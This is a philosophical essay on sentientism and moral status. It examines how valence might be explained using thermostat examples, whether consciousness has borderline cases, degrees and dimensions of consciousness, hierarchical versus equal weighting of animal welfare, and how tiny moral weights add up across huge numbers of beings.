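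On an evaluative account, an unpleasant experience represents something as bad for the one who has it, as the pain of a burn represents damage to one's hand. An ordinary thermostat registers that the room is cold, which does the thermostat no harm. But some boilers have a frost thermostat, which turns the boiler on when its pipes are about to freeze. This device registers a danger to the system it belongs to and sets off a response that removes the danger. An evaluativist might reply that frozen pipes damage a boiler without being bad *for* it. However, an affective sentientist thinks that things can be bad for a being only if it can have pleasant or unpleasant feelings. If she also explains those feelings by what is bad for the being, she seems to argue in a circle.

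An imperative account treats an unpleasant experience as a command, roughly "less of this!" The ordinary thermostat fits this account better. At 19 degrees it sends a signal whose function is to make the room less cold, and the signal stops once the room is warm enough. This is about as simple as a command can be. But we could just as well translate the signal as "more warmth!", which sounds like the command that goes with a pleasant experience. Roelofs and Kuske make the same symmetry argument about electrons and simple organisms.

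Other accounts identify valence with reward. Chalmers mentions the suggestion that affect is reward or expected reward in a system that learns by reinforcement, though he says there is little consensus about it. An ordinary thermostat doesn't learn, but suppose one does. It has to warm a bedroom to 20 °C by seven in the morning, and it can start heating at 6:00 or 6:30. It stores a score for each starting time and picks the time with the higher score. At seven it loses one point for every degree the room is below 20 °C.

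Say the score for 6:30 is −1 and the score for 6:00 is −1.5, so the device starts at 6:30. The night is unusually cold, the room reaches only 17 degrees, and the result is −3, which is 2 points worse than expected. The device moves the score for 6:30 halfway towards this result, to −2, so the next day it will start at 6:00.

If negative valence is negative reward, this device feels bad whenever the bedroom is too cold at seven. If negative valence is instead a negative prediction error (a result worse than the system expected), the device felt bad on this particular morning. On either account, an ordinary thermostat would need only a clock, two stored numbers and a little arithmetic to feel bad.

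Reward has another defect as an account of valence, because it has no natural zero. Suppose the manufacturer adds 10 points to every score and every result. The device makes the same choices, but its result on the cold morning is now +7, so on this account its misery has become pleasure. Prediction error doesn't have this defect, since the result is still 2 points worse than expected. But prediction error fits people badly, because someone whose back hurts exactly as much as she expected is still in pain.

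Chris Heathwood, whom Smithies cites, explains pleasure through desire instead. On his account, being pleased that something is the case means desiring it to be the case while believing that it is. McCarthy ascribes to a thermostat the goal that the room should be OK and, at 20 degrees, the belief that it is OK. If these are a genuine desire and a genuine belief, the thermostat is pleased that the room is OK. Heathwood needn't accept that they are genuine, but an affective sentientist who adopts his account then has to say what a genuine desire is, a question she had hoped to leave to agency theorists.

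### If function doesn't explain valence

An affective sentientist can require a more complicated function, such as weighing several drives against one another, which Roelofs and Kuske point to in brains. But a heating controller that lets the room cool when electricity is expensive also trades off two goals. She could add that the drives must affect attention and memory, or compete for control of the whole body. These requirements are sensible, but she would have to say how much of each is enough. Shevlin's specificity problem, about how closely another system must resemble us, would also arise for valence as it did for consciousness.

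Alternatively, she can deny that function explains valence. She may say that pain is bad because of how it feels, and that no description of signals and scores captures that. This avoids the argument from small devices, but she needs some other reason to think that a conscious thermostat's experience is neutral. The simplicity of the experience isn't enough, because even an extremely simple experience could be unpleasant. If how an experience feels has nothing to do with what a system does, we can't learn by examining the device whether it feels nothing, mild discomfort or agony.

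A middle position is that function reliably accompanies valence without constituting it. We could then learn from people which brain processes accompany pleasure and pain, and look for similar processes elsewhere. Like Birch's method for detecting consciousness, this would work better for animals than for machines. Behaviour is also an uncertain guide to valence. According to neuroscientists whom Chalmers cites, wanting something and liking it depend on different brain systems, and each can occur without the other, so pursuing a goal doesn't show that something enjoys reaching it.

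Restricting moral status to beings with valenced experiences still has some use, because it probably narrows the criterion, though the line is no easier to detect. Suppose someone thinks that a thermostat has a 2 per cent chance of being conscious and, if it is conscious, a 10 per cent chance of having experiences with valence. If she accepts affective sentientism, she should give the thermostat only a 0.2 per cent chance of having moral status, compared with 2 per cent under consciousness sentientism.

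Explaining valence entirely by function may also leave it unclear why consciousness matters. Delon uses "valence" for something that needn't involve feeling. He argues that valence doesn't require sentience, and that any non-sentient "sites of valence" would have moral status. A sentientist can reply that only felt valence counts. But if she thinks a state's function makes it good or bad for the one who has it, she has to explain what the feeling adds.

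### What the restriction costs

The main drawback of affective sentientism is that it excludes Vulcans, though some philosophers accept this. DeGrazia imagines angels who are conscious but have no feelings, and who do some things simply because they are right. In his view, the angels lack moral status because aims that a being doesn't care about emotionally aren't enough to give it interests or welfare. Shepherd finds this judgement somewhat compelling, but he feels the same about Chalmers's judgement that killing a Vulcan would be monstrous. Someone who is equally torn shouldn't adopt affective sentientism merely to avoid granting moral status to thermostats, since they would also have to accept a doubtful verdict about thinking beings.

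Limiting moral status to beings that can feel pleasure or suffering probably makes little difference to how we should treat animals. Chalmers thinks that experiences that feel good or bad are among the most primitive in evolution, so animals that are conscious at all can very probably feel pain. The limit may matter much more for machines. Engineers know how to build at least analogues of perception and thought, but they have no standard way to build feelings, so Chalmers thinks we may well create conscious AI systems before we create any that feel pleasure or pain. Affective sentientists could treat those systems as tools, and they might deliberately build machines without feelings to avoid harming them. Chalmers thinks that such machines may have full moral status if they can consciously think.

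## Whether consciousness has borderline cases

Both forms of sentientism need consciousness to begin somewhere, and sentientists have struggled to say where. They might answer that it has no exact beginning. Nobody can say which hair separates being bald from not being bald, but we don't conclude that everyone is bald. If consciousness is like baldness, sentientists can admit that some animals are borderline cases and still be sure that people are conscious and thermostats aren't. They could also resist Chalmers's argument that even thermostats might be conscious, since it relies on his doubt that consciousness could be vague.

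### A fact we can't find, or no fact at all

A man who loses his hair one strand at a time will eventually be bald, but on the way he will be a borderline case. Counting his hairs then wouldn't settle whether he is bald, because there is no further fact to discover. By contrast, there is a fact about whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, although nobody will ever know it.

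Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* describes earthworms as moving around purposefully but having rudimentary nervous systems and doing few different things. We find it hard to say whether they are conscious. They could be a borderline case, like the balding man, or there could be a fact that we are missing, as with Caesar, and our difficulty doesn't tell us which.

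Philosophers called epistemicists think that even "bald" has an exact cut-off, which we can't discover. Schwitzgebel (2023) suggests in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false* that they can still ask whether consciousness is more like being green, where we rarely care about the exact edge, or more like an electron's being in its lowest energy state, where there is a clean natural division.

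An experience can have indefinite content without being a borderline case of consciousness. If you picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles, you are still definitely having an experience. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, grants that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle, but denies that it can be vague whether there is any experience at all.

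### The case for a sharp edge

Simon compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it shines at all. The comparison is appealing because when we try to imagine a snail that is neither conscious nor unconscious, we imagine either nothing or some faint feeling, which would make the snail conscious.

Michael Antony developed this intuition into an argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). We can conceive of borderline baldness by imagining a row of men, each with slightly more hair than the last. To conceive of borderline consciousness, we would need something that could vary in the same way. Having a point of view won't work, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Brain structure won't work either, because our concept of consciousness doesn't specify which structures matter; materialists and dualists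 can share the concept while disagreeing about what consciousness is. Antony concludes that the concept is sharp.

The earlier *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) argues that if the concept of consciousness is both sharp and correct, then common theories that identify consciousness with complex physical or functional states are false. The argument requires the concept to be correct because we can have a sharp concept of something that isn't sharp. In the nineteenth century, for example, many people would have said that nothing could be borderline alive, because a thing either has a vital force or lacks it, but we now think viruses are borderline cases of life.

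Simon argues that consciousness can't have borderline cases. His first premise is that whenever something is a borderline case, some description of it would show any sufficiently competent speaker why. For example, a speaker who knows that someone is 5 feet 10 inches can see that, in some contexts, the person is a borderline case of "tall". But if we can conceive of zombies, then for any physical description of a snail, we can conceive of something that fits it but has no experience, so the description can't show that the snail is a borderline case of consciousness. Familiar cases such as drifting off to sleep aren't clear counterexamples, because there might be an exact moment at which experience stops.

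Both arguments rely on our failure to imagine or describe a borderline case, but we would probably fail even if borderline cases existed. Schwitzgebel argues that we ask for something impossible when we ask what a borderline state is like, because there isn't determinately anything it is like. Similarly, if we looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only clearly bald people, we wouldn't see anyone who was borderline bald, however many there were. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds an explanation based on Thomas Nagel's account of imagination. On that account, we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves in a state that resembles it, so an attempt to imagine a borderline experience would at best be borderline conscious too.

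Simon's premise about descriptions is also more plausible for "tall" than for "conscious". People used the words "gold" and "alive" for centuries without knowing what gold or life is. Schwitzgebel suggests that people in 1500 might have thought that lead shades gradually into gold and that life has a sharp edge, which is nearly the opposite of the truth. Even with a full description of a virus, they might not have seen that it was borderline alive. If our understanding of consciousness is as poor as theirs was of life, we shouldn't expect to recognise its borderline cases from a description.

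### The case for a vague edge

These replies weaken the argument for a sharp edge, but they don't show that the edge is vague. The main reason to think it is vague is that nearly everything scientists have proposed as the basis of consciousness comes in degrees. In global workspace theory, for example, consciousness depends on sharing information. Even jellyfish and snails share some, since nerve signals coordinate movements of their whole bodies, and the theory doesn't determine exactly how much is enough. Other theories require flexible learning, but learning can be more or less flexible, and memories can last longer or shorter.

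Human perception may provide examples of borderline consciousness. People usually see a picture shown for 200 milliseconds before another image masks it, and usually miss one shown for 30. At durations in between, they are often unsure whether they saw anything. Schwitzgebel allows that there may be a hidden fact in every such case about whether the person consciously saw the picture. But if consciousness depends on being able to report what one saw, some of these cases might be borderline, because a person could report the picture in answer to one question but not another.

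David Papineau defends a different kind of indeterminacy, using an example from Ned Block. Suppose a people have a word for whale oil, and traders start selling them a petroleum product that looks and works the same. Their word applies to the new product if it refers to anything with that appearance and use, but not if it refers to a substance from whales, and they may never have settled which. Papineau thinks "consciousness" is similarly unsettled between, for instance, a certain brain state and the function that state performs. In people the two always occur together, so we have never had to choose. *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (Chin 2015) defends a similar view.

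For a sentientist, Papineau's view may be more troubling than ordinary vagueness, because the doubtful cases could include beings as complex as humans. A silicon duplicate of a human being would perform the same functions without the same brain states, so there might be no fact about whether it is conscious. Schwitzgebel doubts that "conscious" is unsettled in this way. He thinks pains, visual experiences and vivid thoughts share an obvious property, and that the word refers to that property even if we don't know what it consists in. He argues only that the property has borderline cases, as baldness does.

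### Four places where consciousness could begin

Schwitzgebel argues by elimination that consciousness has borderline cases. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates conscious things from the rest, or there are borderline cases. These are the only options, so anyone who rejects the first three has to accept the fourth.

The view that nothing is conscious is hard to believe, and it would leave sentientism without any moral patients. Schwitzgebel adds that it only postpones the question of borderline cases. Someone who thinks philosophers' idea of consciousness is confused will probably still want a word for whatever distinguishes a person in pain from a stone, and that property must have either a sharp boundary or a vague one.

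Panpsychism avoids the question only in its universalist form, on which every collection of particles, however scattered, is conscious. Each particle in your body then belongs to about 10 to the power of 10<sup>79</sup> conscious systems, by Schwitzgebel's estimate. Panpsychists who say that only some combinations are conscious still have to say whether the boundary between those combinations and the rest is sharp or vague.

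That leaves a sharp line or a grey zone. A sharp line might resemble the freezing point of water, where many properties change together. If consciousness began this abruptly, we would expect a similar cluster of changes in the brain and in behaviour. Waking up brings such changes, but consciousness doesn't begin there, since we have experiences in dreams. There is no sign of such a jump across the animal kingdom, where abilities vary almost continuously, or in the development of a foetus.

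Schwitzgebel objects to the possible view that consciousness arrives suddenly while nothing else changes much. He argues that consciousness would then make hardly any difference to how we think or act, and that the ordinary evidence for it, such as people's reports and task performance, wouldn't reveal when it began.

Perhaps only a tiny amount of consciousness appears at first. Schwitzgebel compares this to having a single penny, which is quite different from having no money but buys almost nothing. We would hardly notice such a small beginning, so the lack of evidence for a jump would not be surprising. But it is hard to say which animal has so little consciousness. Lizards, ants and snails all perceive too much, if experience roughly keeps pace with perception, as Chalmers assumed when he considered simpler and simpler systems, down to the thermostat. We would have to look among much simpler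 things, which would bring us close to panpsychism.

This argument doesn't rule out a sharp line. A species might have moderately good senses and only a glimmer of experience, and a small change in the brain might have a large effect that we haven't learned to measure. But someone who believes that consciousness depends on ordinary biological processes has little reason to expect either. We find grey zones almost everywhere else in biology, so she should expect one here too unless she has a strong argument that borderline consciousness is impossible.

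### From a sharp edge to conscious salt

Someone who is certain that consciousness can't be vague can use the same four options to argue for panpsychism. If consciousness has no borderline cases, and a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious things is too implausible to accept, then either nothing is conscious or everything is. We know that we are conscious, so everything must be.

Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, aims a version of this argument at property dualists who, like Chalmers, think that laws of nature connect physical things with non-physical experience. Goff combines their view with the popular theory that the world is precise and only our words are vague. "Tall" is vague, for example, because nobody has decided whether it starts at six feet, an inch higher or somewhere else.

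If "conscious" were vague in this way, it would have several possible precise meanings, and nobody would have chosen between them. Property dualists usually think that we understand what consciousness is simply by having the concept, so they should be able to find these meanings by reflection, as we can with "tall". Goff argues that they can't, because a thing either has an inner life or it doesn't. So they have to accept that "conscious" is precise.

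Suppose that God turned Lot's wife into a pillar of salt by altering one fundamental particle at a time. If she was conscious at the beginning, the pillar isn't conscious at the end, and consciousness is never vague, then altering a single particle must have ended her consciousness. Goff finds this deeply implausible and concludes that these dualists must accept that all macroscopic objects are conscious, including thermostats and not merely the particles in them.

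A physicalist can avoid the conclusion by denying that having the concept of consciousness tells us what consciousness is. Even a dualist might resist the last step, because she already accepts fundamental laws connecting matter with experience, and such laws could contain an exact threshold that nothing explains, as physics contains constants that nothing explains. It would be odd for a law to make consciousness depend on one particle in a woman's body, but it would also be odd for a pillar of salt to be conscious. Still, Goff's reasoning has persuaded some panpsychists. Roelofs and Kuske note that the lack of a sharp and non-arbitrary dividing line often motivates the view that everything is conscious.

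Michael Tye once thought that consciousness was vague, according to *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), but his book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021) divides consciousness into two. He holds that all the basic constituents of matter have consciousness*, a bare what-it's-likeness without content, and that it is never vague whether something has this. A larger thing has it only when its parts form states that represent the world and are ready to guide action and thought. Tye compares this to a play, which may not be elegant as a whole even if each of its acts is. On his view, people are conscious as wholes, but rocks and trees aren't.

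The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Tye's own view draws an arbitrary line, the fault he found in rival theories. Tye admits that it can be vague whether parts form states of the right kind. If so, it seems arbitrary that one borderline arrangement makes the whole conscious while a nearly identical one doesn't.

His distinction doesn't help a sentientist either. If consciousness* is enough for moral status, the boundary is sharp, but every electron has moral status. If moral status also requires states that guide action and thought, she can exclude electrons, but it can be vague whether something has such states.

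### What each kind of edge costs a sentientist

A sentientist may have hoped to show that consciousness has a sharp boundary while agency has a vague one. She can keep that contrast if consciousness is all or nothing, but then she has to accept either that everything is conscious or that consciousness begins at some exact point. If that point falls between two almost identical species of toad, it may be wrong to injure a toad of one species for fun but not a toad of the other, even though no biologist could find any important difference between them.

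She can say that the line isn't arbitrary like a 50-kilogram weight limit, because only one of the toads can feel things, and she thinks no difference could matter more. So her moral criterion has a rationale, and only the natural fact that feeling starts there is left unexplained. That is a fair defence, though the line would be of little practical use because nobody could find it.

An affective sentientist might not get a sharp boundary even then. If it can be vague whether something is a pain or a tickle, it may also be vague whether it is unpleasant. She could reply that the slightest unpleasantness is still unpleasantness, just as the dimmest light is still a light. But this comparison is less convincing than the original one, because we seem to have sensations, such as the burn of mild chilli, that we can't clearly classify as pleasant, unpleasant or neutral.

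If consciousness has borderline cases, sentientists can't claim that it has a sharp boundary that agency lacks. But they can say that a thermostat is clearly unconscious even though a series of tiny steps connects it to us, just as a man with thick hair is clearly not bald even though a series of tiny steps connects him to a bald man. Agency theorists can likewise say that a thermostat clearly isn't an agent. A critic who accepts borderline cases of consciousness therefore can't reject agency-based views just because they have borderline cases too.

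### Whether vague moral status is a defect

If all and only conscious beings have moral status, and there is no fact about whether a certain snail is conscious, then there is also no fact about whether it has moral status. Simon observes that many people think the moral status of fish, developing foetuses and patients in vegetative states depends on whether they are conscious. He thinks whether these beings could have borderline moral status probably depends on whether they could be borderline conscious.

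Borderline moral status differs from a small amount of moral status. If a mouse matters a little, it definitely matters, and hurting it for no reason wrongs it slightly. If a snail's moral status is borderline, there is no fact about whether hurting it for no reason wrongs it at all.

This may be more tolerable than it sounds, because we already live with vagueness in ethics. Vagueness at the edge of a moral category doesn't make its clear cases less important. Suppose you told a friend you would "probably be around" to help her move house, and she hired a smaller van because of it. There may be no fact about whether you made a promise, but we don't conclude that promises never bind anyone, or that every passing remark is a promise.

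Borderline cases of consciousness would make it harder to decide what to do. Suppose a gardener thinks there is a fact about whether snails are conscious and puts the chance at 10 per cent. She can give a snail's possible suffering a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have. But if she learned everything about snails and found that they were borderline cases, no further discovery could show that they were conscious, so it isn't clear what a 10 per cent chance would be a chance of. Simon mentions the proposal that we shouldn't apply the ordinary rules of probability to borderline cases. If that is right, multiplying by a tenth may no longer make sense.

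She can still act reasonably. If moving the snails to the hedge takes her only a minute, she should move them, since that is clearly permissible and killing them is not clearly permissible. But if she will lose her whole crop unless she kills them, this advice doesn't settle the matter. She might give their interests reduced weight, or she might think that either choice is permissible because neither is determinately wrong. The first policy treats a borderline case as if it mattered to a certain degree. The second could let her do things to millions of snails that would be dreadful if they were clearly conscious.

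Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, gives a reason to prefer something like the first policy. His version of sentientism concerns which beings have interests "worthy of" moral consideration. Selim Berker pointed out to him that worthiness comes in degrees, so on one version of the principle, the more clearly sentient a being is, the more worthy its interests are of consideration. The gardener could then care somewhat about snails without a yes-or-no answer about whether they are sentient. Godfrey-Smith also expects better science to divide what we call sentience into several properties, each of which might call for a different kind of concern.

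His proposal fits his view of ethics. He thinks we discover how far sentience extends but decide how far to extend moral consideration, and that this decision can be more or less reasonable. On that view, a vague boundary leaves us with a choice, much as a country has to choose an age at which people become adults. Someone who thinks moral status is a fact independent of our choices will find this harder to accept, because for her a snail's claim on us shouldn't depend on which policy we find convenient. She can still say there is no fact in the snail's case, but then she can't criticise people who treat snails differently for getting the answer wrong.

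It also matters how many things are in the grey zone. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether the zone among living animals contains only jellyfish and their relatives or everything from jellyfish to lizards. If the zone is that narrow, sentientism still settles which animals count in nearly all our dealings with them, but if it extends to lizards, a great many of those dealings are left unsettled.

Engineers could create further borderline cases. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, an essay by Schwitzgebel, points out that an AI system could share some information with only some of its later processes, and so have a workspace only partly like ours. If global workspace theory is correct, there might be no fact about whether such a system is conscious, and a company could run millions of copies of it.

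## Degrees and dimensions of consciousness as a basis for moral weight

A sentientist could say that beings matter to different degrees, instead of looking for a single line between those that matter and those that don't. If a thermostat has a flash of experience, it counts, but too little for anyone ever to need to consider it. This fits the way many people think about animals. They believe that a dog matters more than a fly, but that the fly still matters. And if moral weight shrinks gradually towards zero, the exact point where it reaches zero may seem unimportant.

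It is easy to confuse how conscious a being is with how intense its experiences are and how much its welfare matters. A man lying in a dark room with toothache experiences less than a man looking at a mountain range, but his pain is more intense than anything the other man feels. We can't infer from either fact whether his toothache matters more than an equally painful one in a pig. A sentientist who wants thermostats to count for very little has to say which of the three she takes to be low in their case.

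### Whether one being can be more conscious than another

Doctors who assess brain-injured patients often use a scale of levels of consciousness that runs from coma to full wakefulness, with various kinds of sleep in between. Extending this scale to animals would assume that it works for people, and Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in 2016 that no single scale does. They also argued that we probably can't rank individuals by how conscious they are, as we can by height or blood pressure. A vivid dreamer has rich experiences but can't answer a question, while someone dozing off in a lecture can answer one slowly but is hardly aware of the room. There seems to be no point in asking which of them is more conscious until we say which feature interests us.

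Some philosophers deny that phenomenal consciousness comes in degrees. *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on the Brains Blog, holds that a mental state either is phenomenally conscious or isn't, and that talk of partial phenomenal consciousness makes no sense. A patient may be only partly awake as an anaesthetic takes effect, but there is definitely something it is like to be partly awake.

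This doesn't rule out degrees of consciousness. Simon, who also thinks consciousness is all or nothing, compares it to a light that can be bright or dim once it is on. If he is right, we need to know what feature of consciousness corresponds to brightness.

In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Andrew Lee argues against the best-known objections to the idea that consciousness comes in degrees. He thinks the answer depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, but that most theories imply that it does. He also gives an account of what makes degrees of a property count as degrees of consciousness. This is needed because a theory may include several properties that come in degrees. Integrated information theory uses a single number, Φ, but one global workspace might hold more information than another, hold it for longer, or broadcast it to more modules. A workspace theorist has to decide which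 of these differences, if any, would make one subject more conscious than another.

Ordinary language gives some support to the idea that consciousness comes in degrees. Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, note that some researchers ask which creatures are more conscious, while others claim that the question is meaningless. Whichever side is right has to explain why competent speakers on the other side are confused about the word. Lee and Mankowitz argue that the question makes sense, because "conscious" sometimes works like "tall", which we can combine with "more" or "slightly".

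### Five dimensions

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, think that the question whether a human is more conscious than an octopus barely makes sense. They propose describing each species by a profile with five dimensions:

- **Perceptual richness** is the amount of detail in an animal's conscious perception. It applies to one sense at a time. In vision, it depends on how much the animal takes in at once, how small a difference it can detect, and how well it sorts what it sees into categories.
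- **Evaluative richness** is how finely an animal's good and bad feelings respond to its situation. Rats will enter a cold chamber to drink sugar solution, and they put up with more cold for a sweeter drink, which suggests that they weigh the two on a common scale.
- **Unity** is the extent to which an animal's experiences at one time belong to a single point of view. Birds lack the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a mammal's brain. For much of a pigeon's visual field, a task it has learned with one eye doesn't carry over to the other.
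- **Temporality** is how far experience is integrated over time. It covers both the smooth flow from one moment to the next and the ability to relive the past or imagine the future. Scrub-jays, for example, plan ahead when they decide where to store food.
- **Selfhood** is an animal's awareness of itself as distinct from the world. The simplest kind separates changes in the body from changes outside it. A richer kind lets an animal recognise a mark in a mirror as a mark on its own body, and the richest involves awareness of oneself as the subject of a stream of experiences.

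Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than we do and less detailed visual ones, so we can't rank the two species overall even on perceptual richness alone. Comparing species across several dimensions doesn't give an overall ranking either. Birch and colleagues conjecture that experience is more unified in mammals than in birds. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025), which applies their framework to crows, jays and their relatives, finds that these birds stand out for temporality, even compared with humans. Suppose we give a jay and an elephant the invented scores below, out of ten, for unity and temporality.

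| | Temporality | Unity | Total with equal weights | Total if temporality counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay | 8 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Elephant | 5 | 8 | 13 | 18 |

The elephant scores higher if all five dimensions have equal weight, but the jay scores higher if temporality counts double. The profiles give no basis for choosing the weights. Real scores would also be hard to get, since nobody has numerical measures of all five dimensions, and researchers have hardly studied smell or selfhood in corvids.

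We can compare two beings without weighting the dimensions if one scores higher on all of them. But even a person may not score higher than a conscious thermostat on unity. If the thermostat has only one simple experience at a time, its consciousness is perfectly unified, whereas a patient whose surgeon has cut the connection between her brain hemispheres may have two streams of experience. Nobody would conclude that this gives the thermostat a moral advantage over the patient. So the dimensions describe how consciousness varies, but which of them matter morally is a separate question.

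Evaluative richness looks the most relevant to an affective sentientist, but it measures how finely an animal's feelings vary, not how strong they are. An animal that felt only contentment or agony would score low but could suffer intensely. Temporality could raise or lower moral weight. A dog that could look ahead would dread the vet all week, but it could also comfort itself with the thought that the pain would soon end.

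### Equal interests and unequal status

Even if we knew how good or bad each animal's life can be, we would still have to decide how to weigh that welfare against our own. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book, Kagan distinguishes two approaches. Unitarians, such as Peter Singer, hold that equal interests count equally no matter who has them. Hierarchical views, one of which Kagan defends, hold that the same amount of pain matters less in a being with lower moral status.

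In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo illustrates the difference with a choice between saving an elephant and saving a mouse. On Singer's view, we may have reason to save the elephant because it can suffer more. Kagan accepts that reason and adds that the same amount of suffering matters more in the elephant than in the mouse.

Hierarchical and unitarian views can lead to the same decision. Gottlieb and Fischer imagine that we can spare either five people or 2,500 pigs ten minutes of pain. Suppose each individual stands to lose 5 units of welfare, and a hierarchical view gives a unit of pig welfare a thousandth of the weight of a human one. Helping the people is then worth 5 × 5 = 25, and helping the pigs is worth 2,500 × 5 × 0.001 = 12.5. A unitarian can't give the pigs' welfare less weight, but she may think that each pig has only 0.005 units at stake. Helping the pigs is then worth 2,500 ×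 0.005 = 12.5, so she also helps the people.

However, her way of putting people first depends on the facts about pigs. If welfare consists of pleasure and pain, and the pigs' pain is as intense as the people's and lasts as long, then each pig loses as much as each person and she has to help the pigs, whereas a hierarchical view can still put people first.

Kagan argues that moral status is hierarchical. He holds that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees and that, unless something special prevents it, a being with more of them should count for more. A common objection is that hierarchical views count the same difference twice. Kagan, for example, suggests that a being's status depends partly on its capacity for welfare. Suppose a mouse can suffer at most a hundredth as much as an elephant. If this also gives the mouse a hundredth of the elephant's status, its worst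 suffering counts for only a ten-thousandth as much as the elephant's.

That is like a judge who shortens a thief's sentence because he stole little, then shortens it again because people who steal little are minor thieves. A second reduction for a clean record would not be double counting. Defenders of hierarchical views can likewise avoid double counting by basing status on something other than welfare, such as the ability to plan or to think about oneself. But then they have to explain why being able to plan makes a toothache matter more. A sentientist might also ask why planning should affect how much a being matters if sentience is what gives it moral status.

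A smooth scale would also give some people slightly higher status than others, because people differ in their mental capacities. Kagan accepts this, since the differences would be too small to affect what we do, but many people don't. He therefore suggests that there may be only about half a dozen levels of status, with all ordinary adults at the top. Purely as an illustration, he puts apes and dolphins on the level below people, then dogs and pigs, then rabbits and cows, then fish and reptiles, and finally insects and spiders.

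He uses so few levels because he thinks moral rules should suit agents with our limited knowledge and motivation. We couldn't reliably sort animals into a hundred grades. This is a sensible way to design rules, but it replaces one boundary with several, and an animal near the edge of a level could easily have gone into the next one. The same reasoning might also justify leaving thermostats out, since a rule requiring us to consider every device would be hard to follow. But we would then be leaving them out because of our own limitations, which seem irrelevant to whether a thermostat matters for its own sake.

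### Estimating welfare ranges

Unitarians who want to compare species need some idea of their welfare ranges. Rethink Priorities has tried to estimate these for farmed animals, in a project led by Bob Fischer, who edited the resulting book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024). The researchers assumed for the sake of the exercise that welfare consists of pleasure and pain and that equal amounts count equally. They looked for evidence of about ninety traits that might go with a wider range, such as play, anxiety-like behaviour and flexible learning, and combined the results of several models.

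In 2023, Rethink Priorities released estimates of animals' welfare ranges on a scale where the human range is 1. The medians were 0.52 for pigs, 0.33 for chickens, 0.07 for bees and 0.002 for silkworms. These figures allow for the chance that the animal isn't sentient. The estimates are very uncertain. For chickens, the middle 90 per cent ran from 0.002 to 0.87, so a chicken's range could be nearly as wide as ours or several hundred times narrower.

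If we take the medians at face value, the worst suffering of three chickens is about as bad as the worst suffering of one person. Many people think this gives chickens too much weight. A chicken has a few hundred million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so measuring welfare ranges by neuron count alone would put a chicken's well below a hundredth of a person's. But more neurons may not make pain worse, since many of ours handle tasks such as language and fine movement.

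The traits may also be a poor guide to how intensely an animal feels. An animal that solves problems quickly may not feel pain any more intensely than a slower one, and its cleverness might even reduce its suffering by helping it cope. A model that counts traits also has to weight them, even if only equally, and evidence about animals doesn't settle what the weights should be. The traits are even weaker evidence of feeling in devices, since a programmer could make a toy robot play without giving it any feelings.

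### How many devices equal one person

Suppose we nevertheless had a weight for some simple device. Let *w* be how much it matters that one such device suffers as badly as it can for an hour, where the same hour for a person counts as 1. If we simply add, *n* devices matter as much as one person when

*n* × *w* = 1, so *n* = 1 / *w*.

As long as *w* is above zero, 1 / *w* is finite, and any larger number of devices outweighs the person. This is true even if a sentientist sets *w* at a billionth or a billion-billionth.

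The required numbers may be achievable. On a crude version of recurrent processing theory, a pair of units that keep each other active is conscious. The fast memory of a processor contains about 268 million such pairs in 32 megabytes. Suppose these pairs can also suffer.

| Weight of one pair | Pairs that equal one person | Processors that contain them |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 1 billion | About 4 |
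| One trillionth | 1 trillion | About 3,700 |
| One quadrillionth | 1 quadrillion | About 3.7 million |

A person who gave each pair a billionth of her own moral weight would have to accept that torturing her for an hour would be less bad than an hour of suffering in the memory of five processors.

However, the number of pairs affects the sum only if their experiences feel good or bad. Even if they do, we can't tell how to help the pairs without knowing what affects those experiences, just as we wouldn't know how to help conscious electrons despite their enormous lifetimes. The problem is therefore worst for beings that we know how to hurt.

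Even if a sentientist gives each insect very little weight, insects may count for a lot in total. Sebo is very unsure whether insects are sentient, but he reports that insect farms kill trillions of them a year and that insecticides kill quadrillions. If each insect had a welfare range 0.002 times a human's, which is the median estimate for silkworms, a trillion insects would have a combined welfare range equal to that of two billion people. Nematode worms may also count for a lot in total. Each has only a few hundred neurons, but by one estimate that Sebo cites, they have more neurons in total than any other kind of animal.

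### Three ways to stop the numbers

She could give zero weight to anything below a certain level of consciousness. This works because the weights of any number of such beings would still add up to zero. But it adds another boundary, and a being with zero weight doesn't matter for its own sake, so if any being below that boundary is conscious, consciousness sentientism is false.

She can make the cutoff less abrupt by letting weight grow gradually from zero at the threshold. For example, on a scale of consciousness from 0 to 1,000, a being's weight might be its score minus a threshold of 10. A person who scores 1,000 would then have a weight of 990, and a worm that scores 11 would have a weight of 1. Raising the threshold to 10.5 would hardly affect the person but would halve the worm's weight, and raising it to 11 would reduce the worm's weight to zero. This matters little for one worm, but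 if a decision affects a trillion worms, the right choice may depend almost entirely on where the threshold is.

Alternatively, she could reject simple addition. Suppose the first device has weight *w*, the second adds half as much, the third a quarter, and so on. The total then never exceeds 2*w*, however many devices there are. But the total can grow without limit even if each device adds less than the one before. It would do so, very slowly, if the second added half of *w*, the third a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on. If *w* is a billionth of a person's moral weight, the number of devices needed to equal one person would have over 400 million digits, so the total would still be limited in practice.

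If we applied either rule to people, the millionth victim of a famine would count for almost nothing, which is appalling. So the sentientist has to restrict the rule to simple beings and say which beings are simple enough. The rule also makes each being's importance depend on how many others there are. Whether I should spare a beetle could then depend on how many beetles are suffering on another continent, or suffered in ancient Egypt, if she includes them in the total.

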